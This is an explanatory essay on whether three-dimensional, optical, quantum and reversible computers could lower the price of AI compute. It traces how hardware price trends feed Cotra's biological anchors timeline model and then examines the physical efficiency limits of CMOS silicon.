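# Three-dimensional, optical, quantum and reversible computers as sources of AI compute

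## How AI compute is measured, and four proposed sources of more

Three-dimensional, optical, quantum and reversible computers are four kinds of machine that engineers have built or proposed to succeed or supplement the ordinary silicon chip. They matter to artificial intelligence because they could affect the price of computation, or compute. Developers have improved AI systems in large part by using more compute, and some forecasts of advanced AI assume that compute will keep getting cheaper for most of this century, although conventional chips should reach a limit well before then. One such forecast is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. It uses biological quantities, such as the amount of processing in a human brain, to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative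 AI (one whose economic effect is comparable to that of the industrial revolution), and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. The research institute Epoch AI names better algorithms, falling computation prices and a growing willingness to spend as trends that bear on the second estimate.

### FLOP, and what one can divide it by

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on two decimal numbers. *AI safety forecasting questions* (Sempere, 2023) counts each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division as one FLOP, whatever the size of the numbers. But a chip's speed depends heavily on how many bits it uses to store each number, because shorter numbers need smaller circuits. NVIDIA, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common chips for training and running AI models, rates its current Rubin GPU at 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second on 8-bit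 numbers, 4 × 10^15 on 16-bit numbers and 0.033 × 10^15 on the 64-bit numbers used in scientific simulation. The fastest of these rates is more than 500 times the slowest, so a figure in FLOP means little without the number format. The figures below are for 8-bit numbers unless the text gives another format.

FLOP is an amount of work, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs it. FLOP per dollar is the number of operations that one dollar buys, counting both hardware and running costs; this is the price measure in Cotra's model. FLOP per joule is the number of operations that one joule of energy pays for, which makes it a measure of efficiency and not of price. (Forecasters also use FLOP/s per dollar, which divides a chip's speed by its purchase price and leaves out how long the chip lasts and what it costs to run.)

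*NVIDIA B300*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a speed of 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the B300, a GPU from the generation before Rubin. It lists a power draw of 1.9 kilowatts, which includes the chip's share of the host processor, the network and the cooling. Dividing speed by power gives 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. An hour on the chip costs $2.26 at the largest cloud companies and $3.00 at retail. In that hour it can perform 1.62 × 10^19 FLOP, so a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP at the lower price and 5.4 × 10^18 at the higher. These are all peak figures, and real programs keep the arithmetic circuits busy only part of the time.

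The price of compute can also change while a chip's speed and power use stay the same. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a one-year rental of the older H100 GPU rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, because demand for AI services grew faster than the supply of chips. A renter's FLOP per dollar therefore fell by 28 per cent in five months.

Energy efficiency has a fairly small effect on the price of compute. If electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the B300 uses 19 cents' worth per hour, while an hour of its use costs at least $2.26. Doubling FLOP per joule would save about ten cents, plus whatever the owner saves on cooling and power equipment. Efficiency matters more where a site has a fixed supply of electricity, because FLOP per joule then determines the most computing the site can do.

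The measures change by different amounts between the B300 and Rubin, the next generation. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives an owner's cost of $3.61 an hour for Rubin in July 2026 and $2.26 for the B300. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 Rubin chips, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts each. That is the maker's planning figure, so the comparison of FLOP per joule is rougher than the others.

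| | B300 | Rubin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 4.5 × 10^15 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 3.9 times |
| FLOP per joule | 2.4 × 10^12 | 7.0 × 10^12 | 3.0 times |
| FLOP per dollar (owner's cost) | 7.2 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 2.4 times |
| Bytes read from memory per second | 8 × 10^12 | 19.2 × 10^12 | 2.4 times |

### Training runs, matrix multiplication and memory

The last row of the table matters because of what AI programs do. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, a computer feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge amount of data. For a language model, the data are fragments of text, possibly trillions of them.

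Most of the arithmetic in this process is matrix multiplication. A network consists of layers, and a layer turns a list of n input numbers into a list of m outputs, each of which is a weighted sum of all the inputs:

y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_in x_n

The weights W form a matrix with m rows and n columns. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer takes about 2mn FLOP, or two per weight. If the computer handles b examples at once, their input lists form a second matrix, and multiplying the two matrices takes 2mnb FLOP. Training requires two more products of the same size, one to carry the error back to the preceding layer and one to calculate the correction to each weight, which brings the total to roughly six FLOP per weight per example. The work in the remaining steps, such as setting negative outputs to zero, mostly grows with the number of outputs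 rather than the number of weights, so it is a small part of the total in a large network.

A processor has to fetch a weight before multiplying by it, and the weights of a large model sit in separate memory chips. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, for example, has 10^8 weights. At one byte each, the B300 takes 12.5 microseconds to read them from memory. Applying them to a single input list takes 2 × 10^8 FLOP, which the chip can perform in about 0.04 microseconds, so its arithmetic circuits would be idle for more than 99 per cent of the time. Fetching the weights once and applying them to many lists reduces this idle time, and on the B300 the reading and the arithmetic take equally long at about 300 lists.

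Training usually allows this, since all the examples are available from the start (although the thousands of chips in a large run must also exchange results, which is another data-moving problem). It is harder when a model writes an answer, because each new word depends on the one before. A single user's answer therefore supplies only one input list at a time, and the operator has to serve many users together to make good use of the fetched weights. Reading the user's question is easier, because all its words are available at once. NVIDIA designed a separate chip, the Rubin CPX, for that stage. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* reports that it has 60 per cent of the standard Rubin's speed on 4-bit numbers but only a tenth of its memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can read from memory), because expensive fast memory would be wasted on that stage.

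The gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed has also widened recently. The B300 can perform about 560 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and Rubin about 910. A new kind of computer that sped up arithmetic but not memory would therefore do little for work that is already limited by memory speed.

### Conventional silicon

CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) is the transistor technology used in practically all digital chips today, and "conventional silicon" here means CMOS. A transistor is a switch controlled by the voltage on one of its terminals, the gate. CMOS circuits pair two types of transistor, one that conducts when the gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. In a resting circuit, one of the pair always blocks the path, so very little current flows. Most of the energy goes into switching. The circuit charges a wire and the gates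 attached to it to turn a 0 into a 1, then drains that charge to turn the 1 back into a 0. Each such cycle turns about CV² joules into heat, where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the wire and gates hold per volt.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, proposed a doubling every year in 1965 and revised the interval to two years in 1975. The law describes what manufacturers have achieved, mostly by making transistors smaller, and is not a law of physics. It covers only the transistor count, but speed and price improved alongside the count for several decades, so people often cite Moore's law for all three.

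Speed improved because of a second regularity, Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every length in a transistor and its voltage shrink by a factor k. Capacitance falls by k and the square of the voltage by k², so each switching cycle uses k³ times less energy. The smaller transistor can switch k times as often, so it uses k² times less power, and it takes up k² times less area. The chip therefore runs faster while producing the same heat per square millimetre. Dennard scaling ended around 2005. Transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, so designers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size, and clock rates stalled at a few billion cycles per second. Since then, adding transistors has increased heat, and designers have sought speed by running many processors in parallel, as in GPUs.

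### The four candidates

A three-dimensional chip has several stacked layers of active circuitry, rather than the usual one, with vertical connections between them. Data can then travel shorter distances over more wires, which should raise both the FLOP/s that a program reaches in practice and the FLOP per joule.

An optical processor performs arithmetic with light, for instance by dimming a beam in proportion to a weight. Its designers mainly want more FLOP per joule, but also more FLOP/s.

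A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are physical systems, such as single ions or superconducting circuits, that can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It makes the possible results interfere so that right answers become likely. Certain problems take far fewer steps on a quantum computer than on a conventional computer, but it is not meant to improve any of the measures above.

A reversible computer erases no information as it computes, so its circuits can recover most of the energy used in each step. This would raise FLOP per joule, but it would raise FLOP per dollar only to the extent that energy contributes to the cost of computing.

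### Four questions from 2023

Sempere, with David Mathers, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, drew up a long list of questions about the future of AI for Open Philanthropy, which wanted better models of AI progress. Four of them are labelled "Exotic computing techniques". The first is how likely it is that one or more of the leading GPUs on the market will be "3-d" by 2031. The second is "By what year will 3k optical computers first be sold?", and the third is the same question about quantum computers. The fourth is by what year buyers will have bought 3,000 computers "which employ reversible computation". How much computing 3,000 machines would provide depends on the size of each machine. The list carefully defines a FLOP, but it does not define a 3-D chip or an optical computer, and much of the answer depends on those definitions.

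Each question on the list has one to three stars for importance. The questions about 3-D and optical computing have two stars, and those about quantum and reversible computing have one. A question about the FLOP/s per dollar of NVIDIA's most advanced chip in 2025 has three, so the compilers consider the near future of conventional silicon more important than its possible successors.

They give their reason for asking under the first question, but word it to cover the whole group. They write that the questions bear on Cotra's model because "it expects available compute to grow largely through these", and because the model implies that the world needs much more compute before anyone is likely to be able to train a transformative AI. A footnote makes an exception for a "very, very large amount of algorithmic progress".

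The reason for asking these four questions depends on two claims, one about where the future compute in Cotra's model comes from and one about how much compute transformative AI needs. Either claim could be wrong regardless of how the machines develop. A leading GPU might count as 3-D by 2031 without making compute cheaper than the existing trend would. Optical computers might never sell in thousands while AI advances on conventional silicon. What follows examines the four questions for each machine, and then the reason for asking them.

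## How the biological anchors model turns hardware prices into dates

For each year up to 2100, Cotra's model gives the probability that some developer could afford enough compute to train a transformative AI. Hardware prices affect only how much compute the developer can buy, which depends just as much on the size of its budget.

Let T be the number of FLOP that the training run would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows T, so Cotra gives it a probability distribution instead of a single value. Better algorithms reduce the requirement, and A(t) is the factor by which they have reduced it by year t. If the budget is S(t) dollars and a dollar buys P(t) FLOP, the developer can afford S(t) × P(t) FLOP. The result for year t is the probability that

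T / A(t) ≤ S(t) × P(t)

*Transformative AI and Compute* points out that the effects of algorithms, budgets and prices multiply. A tenfold improvement in any of them therefore brings the date forward by the same amount.

### The training requirement

Cotra builds the distribution of T from six estimates, the biological anchors, and weights each by how plausible she finds it. Epoch AI lists these values:

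| Anchor | What it assumes | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much processing as a human brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing rate, and feedback within 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's processing rate, but only as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
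| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 10^3 to 10^6 seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 10^6 to 10^9 seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much processing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All six estimates are much too low | | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors start from a total. For evolution, Cotra assumes that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one processed as much as a nematode worm. The other four anchors start from the brain's processing rate and work up to a total:

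training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of FLOP that the network performs per subjective second, which is the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. D is the number of examples it needs, which rises with the number of weights. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a network that predicts the next word of a text, but might take months for one that plans a business. Cotra named H as her largest source of uncertainty. The three neural network anchors differ in their values of H, which puts their middle estimates about 300-fold apart.

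At the B300's lowest hourly price and peak speed, the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion today, and the short-horizon anchor's 10^32 FLOP about $14 trillion. The combined distribution covers an even wider range, with non-negligible probability on everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

### Three trends that level off

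In the model, algorithmic progress, budgets and FLOP per dollar each follow a logistic curve, growing by a nearly constant percentage a year at first and then slowing as they near a ceiling.

Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train transformative AI every two to three and a half years, up to a total reduction of one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 finding that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard halved every 13 to 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers could aim directly at that standard, which they cannot do for transformative AI.

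*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra's reasoning on budgets. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that by 2040 a company would pay about $100 billion for the compute in one run, a doubling about every two years. She capped this spending at 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she expected to grow by 3 per cent a year. She chose the cap with earlier national projects in mind, namely the Manhattan Project (about 1.7 per cent of a year's GDP over five years) and the Apollo programme (about 3.6 per cent over its four peak years).

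In the biological anchors model, the cost of a given amount of compute halves every 2.5 years and levels off by 2100, after falling by six orders of magnitude. That million-fold drop is about 20 halvings, which would take about 50 years at the full rate.

The doubling time of 2.5 years is a compromise between two past trends. Under Moore's law, performance doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, while FLOP per dollar doubled only every three to four years between about 2008 and 2018. Cotra thought the recent trend was more informative because it probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through changes in the underlying technology, so she did not want to extend the trend from one slow decade over half a century. An adviser had also told her that a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years looked plausible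 because NVIDIA's A100, new in 2020, was such a large improvement on its predecessor, the V100.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* finds the last two of these reasons weak. It predicts that the price of compute will halve every three to four years or more slowly, and puts the chance that Cotra's hardware milestones are too optimistic at about 80 per cent. It also objects that she enters each trend as a single number, so the final probabilities don't reflect her uncertainty about the trends. A reader replied that wider uncertainty would make early dates more likely as well as late ones. So far, prices have fallen faster than the comment predicted. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds growth of about 49 per cent a year for AI chips, which means the price of a given amount of performance halves roughly every 1.7 years, although it counts only the purchase price.

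In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which she shared the report, Cotra called her quantitative estimates "very much in flux". In the report itself, she described the hardware price forecasts as the ones most "likely to be knowably mistaken", since she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. She considered her price forecasts fairly solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky and likely incorrect" after that.

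### Past the silicon plateau

The year 2040 is also roughly when the forecast fall in prices uses up the improvements that Cotra could name. She saw room for about a 144-fold gain within conventional silicon over some 20 years. That is a little over seven doublings, which would take 18 years at the rate she assumed. She capped the total gain at a million-fold, so reaching the cap would require a further gain of almost 7,000-fold from other sources.

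Cotra "would bet" that FLOP per dollar will eventually pass the plateau, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Hadshar reproduces the few sentences on page 32 of the report where Cotra gives her reasons. The first is possible "unknown unknown" improvements to silicon chips. The second is a possible switch to "an exotic form of hardware". She singles out optical computing because "at least some companies are actively working on" it, and adds that three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing "seem somewhat more distant".

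The passage doesn't estimate what an optical computer would cost or when one might go on sale. It relies mostly on history. Computing moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and performance kept improving through the changes. That record makes another change more plausible, but it doesn't help in choosing between the four candidates, and it can't show that the next change will come as soon as silicon levels off.

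The model has no separate variable for any of the four types of computer. They help justify the height of the ceiling and the later part of a single price curve. This may be why Epoch AI lists optical computing among the things Cotra's report ignores, even though the report discusses it on page 32.

It also means that Sempere and his co-authors overstated how far the model relies on these machines. Between 2025 and 2040, Cotra's assumptions raise budgets 100-fold and FLOP per dollar 64-fold, and silicon could supply most or all of the gain in FLOP per dollar. Their description fits the period after 2040 better, because budgets are then approaching their ceiling and will soon grow only as fast as the economy, while prices still have to fall by a factor of several thousand. Even for that period, Cotra left open how much of the fall would come from new machines and how much from unforeseen improvements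 in silicon.

### The 2022 update

Cotra later corrected the starting point of the price curve. In 2020 she had used the rental price of a V100, a chip from 2018 that was about to become obsolete. The A100 gave two to three times as much computing per dollar. Large companies also paid two to three times less than that rental price, and programs had come to use about half of a chip's peak speed, rather than the third she had assumed. Together these corrections make compute 6 to 13 times cheaper. Hadshar gives her revised figure for 2025 as 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

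Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that in 2020 the model had pointed to a probability of about 15 per cent for transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. She now moved the median to 2040, and readers' calculations under the post put her new probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 35 per cent. Cheaper hardware can explain only part of the ten-year shift in the median, because at the model's rates of growth, compute that is 6 to 13 times cheaper brings a date forward by roughly two to five years. One of her changes pointed to later dates: after a fall in technology shares, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 slightly less likely.

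### What the halving time does to the dates

A simple calculation shows when the rate of price decline starts to matter. Suppose that a dollar buys 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025, that a developer spends $100 billion, and that prices never level off. After n years the developer can buy

3.8 × 10^29 × 2^(n/h) FLOP

where h is the price halving time in years. The table compares Cotra's 2.5 years with 4.1 years, a figure from a forecasting tournament held in 2022.

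| Year | FLOP for $100 billion, halving every 2.5 years | FLOP for $100 billion, halving every 4.1 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1.5 × 10^30 | 8.9 × 10^29 | 1.7 |
| 2040 | 2.4 × 10^31 | 4.8 × 10^30 | 5 |
| 2050 | 3.9 × 10^32 | 2.6 × 10^31 | 15 |
| 2060 | 6.2 × 10^33 | 1.4 × 10^32 | 44 |

The ratio grows tenfold about every 21 years. The slower rate delays the 2040 level of compute by ten years, to about 2050, and the 2060 level by 22 years, to about 2082.

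A fivefold difference is small compared with the uncertainty about T. If better algorithms halve the requirement every three years, it falls about 100-fold between 2020 and 2040. The amounts for 2040 are then equivalent to 2.4 × 10^33 and 4.8 × 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Both exceed the short-horizon anchor's middle estimate and fall well short of the medium-horizon anchor's. Only the genome anchor's middle estimate lies between the two amounts, and that anchor has a weight of 10 per cent.

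New hardware therefore matters in this model mainly for late dates. A forecast that puts transformative AI in the 2030s, or assumes it needs no more than 10^32 FLOP, would change little even if its assumptions about optical computers were quite wrong. But a forecast for the 2070s depends on hardware prices falling further than conventional silicon probably allows.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

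The halving time of 4.1 years comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks or related subjects. The institute put them in teams to exchange arguments in writing, and each team then summarised its reasons. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions that bear on Cotra's inputs.

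One tournament question asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, at which a widely used processor would provide 10^9 FLOP/s at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Nobody forecast a halving time directly, so Hadshar and the institute calculated the rate of decline between the superforecasters' median answers for 2024 and 2050. That rate gives an 80-fold gain over the 26 years. Cotra expected a 144-fold gain from silicon, so the median forecast does not seem to require any new kind of computer before 2050. The comparison is loose because some of Cotra's gain comes from adapting chips to AI, for instance by using shorter numbers, and the tournament question excluded such changes.

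The question also asked for the retail price at a chip's launch, without the discounts that large companies get. This explains most of the gap between the superforecasters' starting point of 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2024 and Cotra's 3.8 × 10^18 for 2025. Hadshar attributes the long-run disagreement mostly to different views on how likely it is that optical computing or another novel technology will make compute much cheaper.

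Several teams discussed that possibility. One thought a novel technology was the strongest argument for a very low price and named optical neural networks as a promising example. Another repeated Cotra's list of four and thought such machines could keep FLOP per dollar doubling every three to four years past 2040, or even restore the old rate of every one to two years. A participant in a third team expected quantum computing to make computation cheaper much sooner, which misjudges what quantum computers are for. Another suggestion was that advanced AI might find ways to cut the cost.

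The team that favoured optical networks also said prices could stay high if transistors reached physical limits, GPUs gained less from adding parallel processors, and no new technology was ready to take over. A second team cited the obstacles in *More Moore*, a 2021 chapter of the chip industry's roadmap, and pointed out that progress tends to get harder once engineers have made the easy improvements. A third warned that a new technology might raise prices. Another argument was that FLOP rates could stop rising while memory kept improving, as Apple's recent processors seemed to suggest, which would make computers more useful without changing the price of a FLOP.

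These brief notes by generalists contain no estimates of the speed or cost of a particular machine. The price data were also poor. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures, and it blamed an outdated Wikipedia article for forecasts of future prices that were worse than prices already available. By 2023, actual FLOP per dollar was outside the superforecasters' 90 per cent interval for 2024. If the forecasters extrapolated from the same bad data throughout, the bad starting point distorts the forecast rate of decline less than the forecast price level, but it is still a reason not to rely heavily on the 4.1 years.

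### From 2050 to 2090

Hadshar then put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and kept her distribution of T. Of the two middle rows below, one combines the answers within each forecaster's range that favour early dates (low prices, high spending and fast algorithmic progress), and the other combines those that favour late dates (high prices, low spending and slow algorithmic progress).

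| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, early case | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, late case | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |

Slower growth in spending contributed more to the 40-year shift than slower progress in hardware. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and the cost to double every 8.4 years after that. To represent Cotra's forecast, Hadshar used $1 billion in 2025 and a doubling every 2.5 years. Over the 25 years to 2050, the difference in spending growth comes to a factor of 130 and the difference in price decline to a factor of 15, though the ceiling on budgets would reduce the first factor somewhat. The lower starting budget accounts for almost another factor of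 30. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the compute needed for training to halve every 1.6 years, which made the dates earlier than they would otherwise have been.

Most of the low forecasts of spending multiplied the cost of recent training runs by a modest factor. The higher ones started from what companies could afford or from the cost of past national projects. Neither method depends much on how hardware will develop, so the shift to 2090 is weak evidence about optical or quantum computers, even though hardware prices contributed to it.

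The superforecasters themselves were more sceptical than the 2090 date suggests. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability for transformative AI by 2070, defined as a rise of more than 15 per cent in world GDP within a year, was 3.75 per cent. Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35 per cent. Evidently most of them doubted that affordable compute would be enough, or that AI would speed up growth so much. The tournament's questions did not cover Cotra's distribution of T, the most disputed part of the model. With a much lower compute requirement, even the superforecasters' inputs are compatible with very early dates.

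### The Moore's law objection

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model comes down to one assumption, that Moore's law continues. In this view, the assumed fall in prices does much more than the biology to make transformative AI look likely this century. Nostalgebraist tested this by changing the assumed improvement in hardware. With no improvement, the model gives a 34 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100, because budgets still grow and algorithms still improve. The chance rises to 52 per cent with an improvement of about 860-fold (144 × 6), and to 78 per cent with the full improvement that Cotra assumed.

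The 18 percentage points added in the first step correspond to the entire 860-fold gain. Some readers mistakenly thought that the 34 per cent already included the 144-fold gain within silicon, so that a sixfold improvement seemed to add the 18 points, and they concluded that the model was nonsense.

Cotra's husband, who disclosed the relationship, replied that the distribution of T covers about 20 orders of magnitude, so each additional order of magnitude of compute should add roughly 5 percentage points to the probability, and the results come close to that. By his count, going from no hardware progress to Cotra's full forecast is a change of about seven orders of magnitude (slightly more than the usual six). He was not surprised that so large a change moves the probability from 34 to 78 per cent, and noted that it affects forecasts for the next 10 or 20 years much less. He also argued that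 the price forecast was not arbitrary, because physics limits how far prices can fall and ordinary technological progress makes a complete halt unlikely.

The reply is convincing about the next two decades and answers the charge of nonsense, but it gives less support to the figure for 2100. Of the 78 percentage points, 44 depend on better hardware, and 26 of those depend on improvements beyond the 860-fold gain, which is already six times what Cotra could find in silicon. In the same results, each order of magnitude changes the probability by about 6 percentage points, so the disagreement over halving times changes it by about 4 points in 2040, when the gap is fivefold, and by about 10 in 2060, when it is 44-fold.

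## How far conventional silicon can still improve

Cotra's forecast for late in the century depends on FLOP per dollar rising past the plateau at which conventional silicon stops improving. This plateau is a limit on price, but it is easy to confuse with the physical limits on how small a working transistor can be and how little energy an operation can take.

Prices can keep falling after transistors stop shrinking, for instance because makers compete harder or buyers keep each chip longer. Transistors can also shrink without getting cheaper, which may already be happening. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* reports a claim by Google's Milind Shah that 100 million logic gates cost about the same now as in the 28-nanometre generation a decade ago, and slightly more in the newest generations.

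### Transistor size

The "3 nanometres" in the name of a manufacturing process no longer measures anything on the chip. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, gives the actual size of transistors in the chipmaker TSMC's "2-nanometre" process as about 45 nanometres. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the distance between neighbouring gates in the 3-nanometre generation as 48 nanometres. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so each takes up, on average, a square about 100 nanometres across.

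Transistors seem to have a lot of room to shrink, since published estimates of the narrowest workable gate range from 3 nanometres down to 0.5, the width of silicon's repeating crystal unit. At such sizes, electrons tunnel through barriers that should stop them, and a few misplaced atoms can spoil a transistor. But manufacturers may stop long before reaching those sizes. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected that the distance between gates would fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in length and width, about 1.6 times as many would fit on a chip.

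Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates when transistors will stop shrinking and how fast GPUs will then be. Its model uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, whose speed depended almost entirely on process size and the number of cores (processing units that work in parallel). The model extends both trends until they reach a limit. It projects that process size will stop falling at about 0.7 to 3 nanometres, with a median date of 2030. Designers could then keep adding cores until about 2033 by giving each one fewer transistors. Speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers.

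These dates depend on the process names. Epoch AI used the names because they had closely tracked the smallest transistor dimension in the past, but if transistors now shrink more slowly than the numbers in the names, extending the old trend overstates future gains. The model also leaves out stacked transistors and the special matrix multiplication circuits that perform most AI computation. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, an Epoch AI analysis of 47 AI chips found that such circuits and shorter number formats make chips about ten times faster than they are on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

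Epoch AI converts the speed limit into 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant chip prices and a three-year life. This looks like a mistake, because a chip with a speed of 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s performs roughly 10^22 to 10^23 operations in total over three years. The figure would be right only if the chip cost one dollar. A $30,000 chip would provide about 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

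### The energy of a switch

A CMOS circuit turns about CV² joules into heat each time it charges a wire of capacitance C to the supply voltage V and drains it again. The power supply delivers all of that energy during charging, as a charge of CV at voltage V. The wire's voltage rises from 0 to V while the charge arrives, so it averages V/2 and the wire stores ½CV². The other half becomes heat in the transistor that carries the current, and the stored half becomes heat when the circuit drains the wire. Each switch in either direction therefore produces ½CV² of heat, unless the circuit changes the voltage gradually, as reversible circuits do.

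Halving the voltage would cut this energy to a quarter. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and they can't go much lower because a transistor doesn't turn off sharply. Heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier even when the transistor is off, and at room temperature the gate voltage must change by at least 60 millivolts to cut that leakage tenfold. In theory a transistor can still switch with a 36-millivolt supply, but it then carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect correcting the resulting errors to use up the energy saved.

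Practical estimates of the lowest useful voltage are higher than the theoretical limit. Studies of multipliers and other circuits found that energy per operation is lowest at around 0.2 volts. Below that, a circuit becomes so slow that leakage during each operation wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Another estimate is 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 keeps leakage down and 0.3 drives enough current. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the energy, and lowering it to 0.2 would reduce the energy twelvefold.

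Reducing capacitance offers less room for improvement. Wires accounted for about half of switching power in 2004, and their share has probably grown since. A centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, a figure that barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Better insulators could reduce capacitance by a factor of about four at most. The remaining option is to shorten the wires, which requires placing transistors closer together.

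Moving data takes much more energy over longer distances. Sending one bit across a chip takes about 0.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and reading one from a separate memory chip takes about 5. Reading one byte from memory therefore uses about as much energy as the B300 needs for 100 operations on 8-bit numbers.

### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer of IBM argued in 1961 that a computer must produce at least a certain amount of heat whenever it erases information. This is another physical minimum, and it does not depend on the voltage or the wires.

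Take a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and reset it to 0 without looking. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The bit has two possible states before the reset and one afterwards, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, that means they receive heat of at least

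E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, the Landauer limit. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^-21, which is kT without the factor ln 2.) Ordinary logic erases information all the time. For example, an AND gate takes two bits and produces one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

NVIDIA's Rubin uses about 1.4 × 10^-13 joules for an 8-bit operation, including power for the rest of the site. That is roughly 50 million times the Landauer limit for one bit, but conventional silicon can close only part of the gap. Each operation requires many transistors to switch. A bare 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation, and a real processor also needs control circuits.

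A chip could not run reliably if its switches used energy near the Landauer limit. The chance that thermal motion pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so a chip with billions of transistors needs barriers of many times kT. Ho and colleagues put the plausible minimum for a reliable switch at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, which is 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit.

### How much efficiency is left

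To estimate the best efficiency that CMOS could reach, Ho and colleagues add the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = QN + cLNV²

They left out the factor of one half in the second term, which makes little difference beside the uncertainty in the inputs:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Q, energy to switch one transistor | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
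| N, switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| c, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| L, length of wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The sum leaves out leakage because it has become small. With older, flat transistors, an H100 would leak about 520 watts even when idle. The fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s would reduce that to about 0.01 watts.

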